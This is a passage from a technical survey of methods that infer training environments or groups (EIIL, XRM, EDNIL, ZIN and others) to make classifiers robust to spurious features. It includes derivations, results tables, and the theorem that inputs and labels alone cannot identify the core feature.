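Difficulty also mattered within groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues built very small subsets of Waterbirds and of a dataset of urban and country cars, taking the same number of examples from each group and varying only how hard those examples were. Choosing the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and often worse. In the JTT experiment with swapped images, the choice within a group made almost no difference, but there the second model also learned from the rest of the training set. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several of the cases where choosing the hardest had failed badly, such as subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds. The very hardest examples are often mislabelled or too unusual to teach the model anything about the class.

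## Inferring environments from a biased model

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a reference model's errors to decide which training examples to upweight. Those errors can also divide the training data into environments for invariant learning, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Invariant learning normally needs data that are already divided, for example by hospital or country, so the difficulty is finding a useful division when none is given.

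### The invariance condition and IRM

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) considers the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows in photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass predicts cows well in both countries but not equally well, while a cow's shape is equally reliable in both. Shuffling the photographs together hides this difference.

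Write Φ(x) for the representation that a network computes from an input x. The invariance condition requires that, for every value h of the representation and every pair of environments,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

For a label coded as 0 or 1, this means that examples with the same representation have the same probability of label 1 in every environment. In the two environments supplied with Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label on 80% and 90% of the images, so it violates the condition. The digit's shape agrees with the label on 75% of the images in both environments, so it satisfies the condition. A network that gave every image the same representation would also satisfy the condition if label 1 were equally common in both environments, so training must also reward accuracy.

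Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore minimises the total loss over the environments under a constraint: a single classifier on top of the representation must be the best possible one in every environment. Enforcing this directly means solving an optimisation problem inside another one. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

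Here R^e is the average loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's outputs. The derivative measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if the classifier became slightly more or less confident.

A classifier that uses only colour is well calibrated on the pooled Colored MNIST data if it is 85% confident in every answer. In an environment where colour agrees with the label on a fraction p of the images, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − p). This is 0.087 where the agreement is 80%, because the classifier is overconfident there, and −0.087 where the agreement is 90%. The penalty is the sum of the squares, 0.015. A classifier that uses only shape and is 75% confident is well calibrated in both environments, so its penalty is zero. With a large enough λ, the IRM objective is lower for the shape classifier,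 even though the colour classifier has a lower average loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, but the proof requires a number of environments that grows with the number of input dimensions. They have no such proof for neural networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two random halves of a dataset don't work as environments, because they have the same distribution and so every feature looks invariant across them. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can also fail, because it can destroy the invariance of the core feature.

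### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turn the penalty around. IRM takes the environments as fixed and looks for a model with a low penalty. Their method, EIIL, takes a model as fixed and looks for environments that make its penalty as high as possible:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability q_i of belonging to the first environment and 1 − q_i of belonging to the second. Start from random values and adjust them by gradient ascent to maximise the penalty of the reference model.
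3. Assign each example to an environment at random according to its final probability.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these environments, with IRM or group DRO.

The quantity that the second step maximises is

$$\sum_{e}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\bigg|_{w=1}\right|$$

where Φ̃ is the reference model and q_i(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e. This step needs only the reference model's outputs, so it is cheap on large networks. On Waterbirds, EIIL took 4.737 hours in total, compared with 4.716 hours for group DRO alone.

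In Proposition 1, Creager and colleagues prove that when the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates the invariance condition puts the examples whose label agrees with that feature in one environment and the rest in a second. They measure the violation by the sufficiency gap, which is the average difference between the two sides of the invariance condition. Suppose the spurious feature z and the label y are both 0 or 1. When z = 1, every label is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. When z = 0, every label is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the gap is 1, the largest possible value.

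For Colored MNIST, the split by agreement compares as follows with the environments supplied with the dataset:

| | Supplied environments | Split by agreement of colour and label |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each | 25,000 and 25,000 | about 42,500 and 7,500 |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% and 90% | 100% and 0% |
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |
| Sufficiency gap of a colour classifier | 0.1 | 1 |
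| IRMv1 penalty of a colour classifier | 0.015 | 2.24 |

After the split, colour's relation to the label reverses between environments. Shape's relation to the label is unaffected because the random label flips that make shape unreliable are independent of the flips that make colour unreliable. The penalty on the colour classifier is 149 times as large as with the supplied environments, so IRM discourages reliance on colour much more strongly.

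The split also makes it possible to remove the shortcut by reweighting alone. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. With the supplied environments, any weighted average leaves colour in agreement with the label 80% to 90% of the time, so colour always predicts the label better than shape does. With the split by agreement, equal weights reduce colour's agreement with the label to 50%, and shape becomes the better predictor. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports results consistent with this calculation, with Group DRO reaching a test accuracy of 10.1% on the supplied environments and 69.7% on environments inferred by XRM.

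### How the environments relate to JTT's error set

A large sufficiency gap doesn't guarantee a useful split. Putting all examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other also produces a gap of 1, but then no feature can be invariant, because the environment determines the label regardless of the image.

Creager and colleagues propose a shortcut for large datasets. They sort the examples into bins by the reference model's output and, within each bin, put the two classes in different environments. This maximises the gap between environments in every bin but does not determine which class goes in which environment. If label 1 always goes in the first environment, the result is a split by class, which is useless. A very confident reference model fills only two bins, one for each answer. Reversing the assignment in one bin then puts all the correct predictions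 in one environment and all the errors in the other. Creager and colleagues found only two occupied bins on Colored MNIST, where they describe the shortcut as equivalent to splitting by errors. Its test accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 68.4% for the full optimisation.

The agreement between the two is no accident. For a two-class model with output s, positive when it predicts label 1, and predicted probability σ(s), a single example contributes

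$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}=(\sigma(s)-y)\,s$$

to the derivative. This is negative whenever the prediction is right and positive whenever it is wrong. The objective adds up these contributions within each environment before taking the absolute value, so it is largest when positive and negative contributions never cancel, which means that all the errors are in one environment. A split by class would let them cancel, and for the 85% confident colour classifier it would give exactly zero. With two classes, then, the ideal result of EIIL's first stage is the same error set that JTT uses, although the optimisation may stop short of it.

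JTT upweights the examples the biased model misclassifies by a fixed factor. IRM instead adds the average losses of the two environments, which gives them equal total weight whatever their size, and adds the invariance penalty. Group DRO adjusts the environments' weights as it trains. Neither IRM nor group DRO needs a fixed upweighting factor, although IRM does require choosing a penalty strength.

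### What EIIL achieved

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did better than IRM with the supplied environments, as expected from the larger penalty, but the 2.9-point advantage is about the size of the variation between runs. A network trained on the images without colour reached 72.6%. Learning from Failure, at its default setting, scored 90.0% on the test set, more than shape alone can explain. It scored 15.0% on the training set because it had learned to predict the opposite of the label each colour usually has in training. That rule works on this test set, so high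 test accuracy here doesn't prove that a model uses shape.

On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment. Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for a single epoch and found that longer training gave worse results. EIIL's worst-group accuracy of 78.7% is 8 points below JTT's, but the two are not directly comparable because EIIL's ERM baseline was also about 12 points lower. Like JTT, EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and its average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

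Other papers report very different figures for EIIL on Waterbirds. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, below their ERM model's 72.8%. They used a smaller network and chose settings on a random sample of the data instead of a set rich in minority examples. Pezeshki and colleagues list 64.5% for EIIL when the validation set has no group labels. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list 87.3%, taken from earlier papers and well above the figure Creager and colleagues published.

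The choice of reference model probably accounts for part of this spread. Huang and colleagues compared reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps, and the two led to very different test results. Ordinary validation accuracy was slightly higher with 500 steps (95.8% compared with 94.7%), so someone without group labels would have had no reason to choose 100. Yet the method does worse with a better-fitted reference model.

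The CivilComments result provides little evidence about whether EIIL can find groups. Creager and colleagues split the comments by the reference model's errors and chose that model as part of the general search over settings. The chosen model gives every comment the same label, so its errors are all the comments of the other class, and the environments were the class labels. The 5.4-point gain came from group DRO over the two classes.

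Adult-Confounded is a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women have the high-income label in training, and the test set reverses these percentages. EIIL reaches 78.8% test accuracy, compared with 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning, in which a second network learns to give more weight to examples with high losses. These accuracies are optimistic for every method, because Creager and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for each one and kept the combination with the highest test accuracy.

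An experiment on the same dataset separates the effect of the penalty from that of the reweighting. EIIL reached 79.8% with both in this set of runs, and 69.2% when the penalty was removed but each environment still had equal total weight. IRM with randomly assigned environments reached only 17.6%, so the inferred split was essential. ERM reached 31.1%, so nearly four fifths of EIIL's improvement over ERM came from reweighting, which JTT also does, and the rest came from the invariance penalty.

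### When the reference model learns the core feature

EIIL's first stage makes the second model avoid whatever the reference model relies on. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the fraction of Colored MNIST labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the training images regardless of this fraction. Shape agrees with it on 75% when 25% of the labels are flipped and on 95% when 5% are. At 5%, shape is therefore more predictive than colour, and ERM learns shape.

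With more than 20% label noise, EIIL matched or outperformed IRM with the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM performed well and EIIL failed.

The failure occurs because the environments are split by whether the reference model agrees with the label. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the reference model uses only shape. Its correct answers form one environment and its errors form the other. Shape's relation to the label reverses between the two, while colour agrees with the label on 85% of the images in both. Colour therefore meets the invariance condition, so an invariant learner will rely on it and fail on a test set where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

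To confirm that the reference model was the cause, Creager and colleagues replaced it with a hand-written rule that uses only colour. EIIL then did well at every noise level. On Waterbirds the reference model doesn't have to ignore the bird entirely, but Creager and colleagues have no general way to choose a suitable one. They suggest using validation data that contain the kind of shift expected later. Without such data, a user can't in general tell from the inputs and labels whether a reference model is wrong in a useful way, as the next section explains.

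### Clustering: GEORGE and heterogeneous risk minimization

A reference model's outputs can help identify groups even among examples it classifies correctly. GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) clusters these outputs separately within each class and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO. In results collected by Garg and colleagues, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, and from 0% to 76.4% on the five-class Colored MNIST, where EIIL reached 72.8%.

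However, Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 12.8% for GEORGE on the two-class version with noisy labels, no better than ERM. They suspect the cause is GEORGE's assumption that all members of a group share one class, whereas the ideal environments on this dataset contain both classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups that Pezeshki and colleagues used to reach 69.7% on Colored MNIST also contain one class each. The clustering itself may have failed to separate the colours.

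Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) clusters training examples by how their spurious features relate to the label, rather than by how similar the examples are. As Huang and colleagues describe it, HRM assumes that the training data are a mixture of environments, each with its own function linking the spurious features to the label. It alternates between assigning examples to functions and refitting the functions, and it uses an invariant model to improve the clusters during training. The original method works on raw features, so it cannot be used for images or text.

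A later version, KerHRM, extends the approach to neural networks through a kernel approximation, but it requires a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran it on 5,000 Colored MNIST images instead of 50,000. Over ten runs, its accuracy on the hardest test set averaged 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

### Competing heads: EDNIL

EDNIL, the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces the clusters with a single network that has several output layers, or heads, on top of a shared representation. Each head f^e stands for one environment and predicts the label in its own way. An example belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

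$$P(e\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'}\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau\big)}$$

Here Ψ is the shared representation and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the assignment favours the best head. On Colored MNIST, one head might learn that red means 1 and another that red means 0. Each image then goes to the head whose rule fits it, which splits the images by whether their colour agrees with their label.

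Three terms in the training loss guide the heads. The first makes their predictions differ. The second keeps the environments independent of the class label. The third penalises differences between environments in the loss of an invariant model, which is trained alongside the heads. If the invariant model has begun to learn shape, this term discourages splitting the data by shape.

The second term prevents the useless split by class, in which one head always answers 1, another always answers 0, and between them they fit every example perfectly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on their version of Adult-Confounded, the full method reached 77.5% accuracy on the reversed test set. Accuracy fell to 41.3% without the second term, about the same as ERM's 40.7%, and to 72.5% without the third.

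Huang and colleagues chose all settings on validation data with the same spurious correlations as the training data, which is stricter than the usual practice. On the hardest test groups or test sets they found:

| | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM with ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (20% label noise) | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
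| SNLI | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, similar to MultiNLI, in which patterns in the second sentence often give away the answer. In the hardest test group, these patterns point to the wrong answer. Even ideal environments raised accuracy on this group by only 4.3 points, so inferring environments better wouldn't be enough to correct the classifier's reliance on these patterns. EDNIL's results on Waterbirds also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

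### Errors on held-out data: XRM

JTT and EIIL both depend on stopping the reference model at the right time. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, instead looks at errors on examples that a model didn't train on:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one of two identical networks on each half.
2. During training, let each network predict the labels of the other half. If a prediction is confident, replace the example's label with it, with a probability that rises with the confidence.
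3. After training, put an example in the second environment if either network gets its original label wrong.
4. Form one group for each combination of class and environment, and train a new model with group DRO.

For C classes and a prediction with probability p, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\Big(p-\tfrac{1}{C}\Big)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes, a prediction replaces the label with probability 0.8 if the network gives that prediction a probability of 0.9, and never if it gives 0.5. The label stays the same if the prediction already matches it. Suppose one network confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The other network, which is training on that image, then probably has to learn it as a landbird, which makes the background a better predictor of its training labels. The two networks thus reinforce each other's reliance on the background. On Waterbirds,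 nearly all the replaced labels belonged to the two minority groups, and their number levelled off during training, so the method needs no exact stopping time.

Pezeshki and colleagues choose the networks' settings by the number of replaced labels. They also use XRM to annotate the validation set, a use that belongs with the later discussion of model selection. These are their worst-group accuracies:

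| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no group labels | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| ERM, group labels for validation only | 66.4% | 55.1% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Group DRO, classes as groups | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
| Group DRO, XRM groups | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO, human group labels | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

On the two image datasets, XRM groups did slightly better than human group labels. The text datasets are weaker evidence because there was much less to gain from training on groups. On CivilComments, ERM with settings chosen using group labels did better than group DRO with either kind of group.

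The inferred groups are also less reliable with other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues dropped examples until all groups were the same size, XRM groups gave 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% for human labels. On CivilComments they gave 44.6%, below the 65.4% from balancing the classes alone. Good results with group DRO therefore don't show that the inferred groups match the real ones.

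### Keeping the groups in the classifier

All of these methods discard the inferred groups once training ends. Neural classification trees, which Garg and colleagues proposed in June 2026, keep them as part of the final network. The network first learns to predict the classes. The method then splits each class's training examples into an "easy" branch, for those the network got right, and a "hard" branch, for those it got wrong. In the next round, the network learns to predict the branch, so a two-class problem now has four outputs. Repeating the process can increase this to eight. For a new image, the highest output determines both the class and the branch.

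Garg and colleagues calculate how many of the first round's errors should come from minority groups. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and suppose the model's prediction follows the spurious feature with probability 1 − ε in every group. The minority share of the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

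For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it implies that the model misclassifies 98% of the minority examples. The JTT reference model misclassified 49% of them, and these examples made up 46% of its errors.

In the experiments, the hard landbird branch contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch contained 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy branches contained 92.3% of the landbirds on land and 89.5% of the waterbirds on water. A hard branch can still contain mostly majority examples. If these rates apply to the training set, about 270 landbirds on land fall outside their easy branch, while the hard landbird branch contains about 150 landbirds on water.

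Without group labels for training or validation, the trees reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On the five-class Colored MNIST they reached 72.9%, less than GEORGE. The method did no better than ERM (93.7% compared with 93.9%) on a version of MNIST in which the task is to separate digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and 8s are rare. The minority there is a rare digit, not a set of examples in which a shortcut points to the wrong answer.

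## Why inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core feature

EIIL helps only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature rather than the core feature, so it would be useful to check this before training the second model. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to check this in general, because two processes with opposite core features can produce the same training data.

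### One distribution, two processes

The counterexample has a binary label and two binary features, which correspond to the shape and colour of the digits in Colored MNIST. Each process has two environments of equal size.

- **Shape is the core feature.** Shape is a coin flip, and the label equals it with probability 0.75. Colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.9 in environment B. This is how Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST.
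- **Colour is the core feature.** Colour is a coin flip, and the label equals it with probability 0.85. Shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.7 in environment B.

Averaged over the environments, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both processes. Once the label is known, the two features are independent of each other within an environment, so the probabilities multiply:

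| Features that match the label | Pooled data | Shape core, A | Shape core, B | Colour core, A | Colour core, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

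For either process, averaging columns A and B gives exactly the pooled column. Someone who knows the environments can tell the processes apart, because only the core feature matches the label equally often in A and B. Without that knowledge, every statistic of the data is the same for both processes, so collecting more examples doesn't help.

A learning algorithm that receives the pooled data must therefore treat both cases alike. Suppose that the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test set. A classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time if shape is core and 10% of the time if colour is core. A classifier that uses colour is right 10% of the time if shape is core and 85% of the time if colour is core. These probabilities imply that even the best compromise, chosen with full knowledge of both possible test sets, is right only about 55% of the time on each.

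### The theorem

Theorem 1 extends the counterexample to almost any dataset. Lin and colleagues define the core features X_v as the direct causes of the label Y, and X_s as the spurious features. For any distribution P(X, Y) pooled from several environments, there is another process with core features X_v′ and spurious features X_s′ such that

$$X_v'\neq X_v,\qquad X_v'\cap X_s\neq\emptyset,\qquad P'(X,Y)=P(X,Y)$$

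In words, the other process produces the same inputs and labels, but at least one feature that was spurious is now core.

The proof relies on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in any order. With one core and one spurious feature,

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid X_s,Y)$$

Read from left to right, the right-hand side describes a process that generates the spurious feature first, then a label that depends on it, and finally the old core feature. Lin and colleagues turn each conditional probability into a causal mechanism with random noise. For the label, they draw η uniformly between 0 and 1 and set Y to the value at which the cumulative distribution of Y given X_s reaches η. The formerly spurious feature is now a direct cause of the label, which makes it core by definition. When there are several core features, the proof swaps only one of them.

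For Waterbirds, the other process would start with a background, choose a label that usually fits it, and then paste in a bird that matches the label. Anyone who knows what "waterbird" means can rule this out, but that knowledge isn't in the images or labels. The theorem allows any process that fits the data, however odd.

### Swapping colour and shape

To test this on images, Lin and colleagues built a second version of Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, by the process in which colour is core. They then trained the same methods on both versions:

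| | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature only | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM with given environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |

The training accuracies of ERM, Learning from Failure and EIIL hardly change between the two versions, which suggests that each method learned nearly the same classifier both times. In both versions, EIIL relied on shape and ERM relied on colour. Only IRM, which received the environments, changed the feature it relied on, switching from shape to colour as its training accuracy rose from 71.4% to 84.9%.

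Creager and colleagues made EIIL fail by reducing the label noise, which made shape more predictive than colour. That change was visible in the training data, whereas the swap in MCOLOR is not.

Learning from Failure scored far higher on the Colored MNIST test set in Creager and colleagues' experiments, so its behaviour on this dataset depends heavily on the implementation and settings. But no settings could make it right on both versions if it uses only the training data.

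### What the methods assume instead

The theorem shows that no method can find the core feature from inputs and labels for every possible data-generating process. A method might still do so for the processes people meet in practice, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a method will fail. A method could also learn one classifier for each candidate feature and leave the choice to someone who understands the task.

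A method that returns a single classifier needs an assumption that favours one process over the others. According to Lin and colleagues, EIIL, Learning from Failure and JTT assume that the first-stage model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature, while HRM assumes that the spurious features differ more between clusters than the core features do. The other entries below follow from how the methods work.

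| Method | Assumption about the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | Examples on which it misleads have the highest losses throughout training |
| Learning from Failure | A network learns it first, and favouring the examples the network already gets right strengthens its influence |
| JTT | An ERM model stopped early relies on it, so errors are more common where it misleads |
| EIIL | The frozen reference model relies on it rather than on the core feature |
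| Correct-n-Contrast | The reference model's predictions or clusters follow it |
| XRM | Networks trained on half the data use it to make confident predictions on the other half |
| HRM | Its relation to the label varies more between clusters than the core feature's does |

These assumptions are reasonable for many image tasks, where a background or a colour is easier to learn than an object's shape. You can check part of them, such as whether a network learns colour before shape, but you can't confirm from the training data that the feature learned first is the spurious one. In MCOLOR, a network still learns colour first, but colour is the core feature.

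Worst-group accuracy doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone has to decide which feature defines the groups. In the pooled data of the counterexample, a classifier that uses only shape is 75% accurate in each of the four groups defined by label and colour. If the groups are defined by label and shape instead, the same classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero. Group labels on a validation set therefore contain information that the training data lack, even when a method never trains on those labels.

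### The same limit for graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a parallel result for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The core and spurious features are parts of the graph, and in the simplest case each graph consists of one of each. Suppose the core part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both of two environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled in equal amounts, both parts disagree 20% of the time. The pooled data would be the same if the two parts swapped roles, so any algorithm given only the pooled graphs and labels must fail in one of the two cases.

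Generating new environments doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods split each graph into an estimated core part and an estimated spurious part, then replace the spurious part with one from another graph and keep the label. If the model has confused the two parts, this swaps the true core parts between graphs instead. In one example, the core part disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the spurious part 15% of the time on average. After the mistaken swap, the core part disagrees 50% of the time, so it no longer helps predict the label, while the spurious part's rate stays at 15%.

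Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that they describe as the minimum for learning to be possible. Variation sufficiency requires every spurious part to change its relation to the label between at least two environments, while the core part's relation stays the same. Variation consistency compares how strongly the hidden variables behind the core part, C, and the spurious part, S, are tied to the label. It requires

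$$H(C\mid Y)\neq H(S\mid Y)$$

in every environment, where H(A | B) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about A when B is known. The intention is that one of the two parts should be more strongly tied to the label in all environments, although either may be the stronger one.

The numbers don't support the claim that variation consistency resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. If shape is core, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 80% or 90% of the time. If colour is core, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 80% or 70% of the time. Colour is always the stronger feature in both cases. Both processes meet both assumptions and produce the same pooled data, so identifying the core feature requires information beyond the data and these assumptions.

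One candidate is a further condition in the theorem for their method, GALA. The method divides the graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly, then looks for a part that graphs with the same label share across the division. The theorem requires subsets between which the spurious parts are unrelated once the label is known. If the assistant is an ERM model, whether the division produces such subsets again depends on which feature the model has learned.

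On three-class synthetic graphs, GALA reached 84.3% accuracy when the core part had a strength of 0.8 and the spurious part 0.6, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the core strength was 0.7 and the spurious strength 0.9, GALA reached 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. However, none of the four datasets was the mirror image of another, so the experiment doesn't test the case that Chen and colleagues proved impossible. They also made the spurious correlation weaker in the validation data than in the training data. Such a validation set would differ between a dataset and its mirror image, so it could help select settings that favour the core part.

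### An auxiliary variable instead of environments

Lin and colleagues' solution uses more information than inputs and labels alone, but less than a full set of environment labels. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or location of a photograph. A small network ρ takes Z as input and gives each example a degree of membership in each of K environments, where K is two by default.

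Write R for the ordinary average loss and R_k for the part of it that comes from environment k, with each example weighted by its membership. Let Φ be the representation, ω the shared classifier and ω_k a classifier fitted to environment k alone. The objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

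The bracket measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if that environment had its own classifier. If the representation contains only core features, a separate classifier doesn't help and the penalty is zero. Maximising over ρ selects the split of the data by Z that makes the penalty largest.

Suppose, for example, that Z reveals the two environments of Colored MNIST. The lowest achievable cross entropy is 0.562 with shape alone and 0.354 with shape and colour. Using a separate classifier for each environment does not reduce the loss for shape, and reduces it by only 0.0085 for the combination. The objective is therefore lower for shape alone only if λ is larger than 0.208 / 0.0085, or about 24. When the environments are this similar, the method drops a useful spurious feature only if the penalty is strong.

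In practice, Lin and colleagues replace the separate classifiers with a squared-gradient penalty like the one in IRM. They first train by ERM while adjusting ρ to increase the penalty, then fix ρ and train with the penalty. As in EIIL, an ERM model guides the division, but ZIN must give examples with the same Z the same assignment, whereas EIIL can assign each example independently.

### The conditions on the auxiliary variable

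Two conditions on Z determine whether ZIN finds the core features. The invariance-preserving condition is that, for every possible division ρ,

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$$

so Z must add nothing about the label once the core features are known. The non-invariance distinguishing condition is that, for every spurious feature X_s^k, some division ρ satisfies

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0$$

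so Z must reveal a change in each spurious feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, given a suitable λ and three assumptions. The classifier must be flexible enough to fit the data, every feature must carry some information about the label that the others lack, and adding another feature must not cancel a spurious feature's penalty. Under similar assumptions, the conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If Z violates the invariance-preserving condition, some other set of features scores better on the objective than the core ones. If no division exposes a spurious feature, including it improves prediction without adding a penalty.

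A division that assigns each example freely violates the invariance-preserving condition, because it could separate examples where shape matches the label from those where it doesn't. Shape would then look as unstable as colour. The same problem arises when Z consists of the inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues class EIIL as violating the condition in this way, so it isn't guaranteed to find the core features.

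They tested the conditions on simulated data in which every example has a position in a square. The spurious feature's relation to the label differs between the lower and upper halves but not between left and right. Worst accuracy is the lowest over four test sets with different spurious correlations:

| Auxiliary variable | Condition violated | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
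| Vertical coordinate | None | 77.2% |
| Horizontal coordinate | Non-invariance distinguishing | 16.8% |
| Input features | Invariance-preserving | 26.0% |
| Input features and label | Invariance-preserving | 58.9% |

On the same data, ERM scored 16.6%, EIIL 58.7%, and IRM with the true environments 70.0%. The horizontal coordinate therefore did not help, and dividing the data by inputs and labels gave almost the same result as EIIL.

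Support from the real datasets is more mixed. On a CelebA task in which gender is spuriously related to smiling, the worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN scored 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM scored 75.0% with environments built from gender. But the seven attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", are human annotations, so using them saves labelling work only if someone has already recorded them. One of them, "high cheekbones", may also depend on whether the person is smiling, which would violate the invariance-preserving condition.

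When classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result with climate to the information climate carries about the land cover itself. They advise against using any auxiliary variable that is a direct cause or effect of the label.

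Choosing Z still takes knowledge that the data don't contain. Suppose shape is the core feature, but its relation to the label drifts over time while colour's stays constant. With time as Z, ZIN would pick colour. Chen and colleagues similarly object that nobody can verify the requirements on Z without further assumptions. Instead of assuming that a network learns the spurious feature first, ZIN relies on an assumption about how time or place relates to the label, which a user may be better able to judge.

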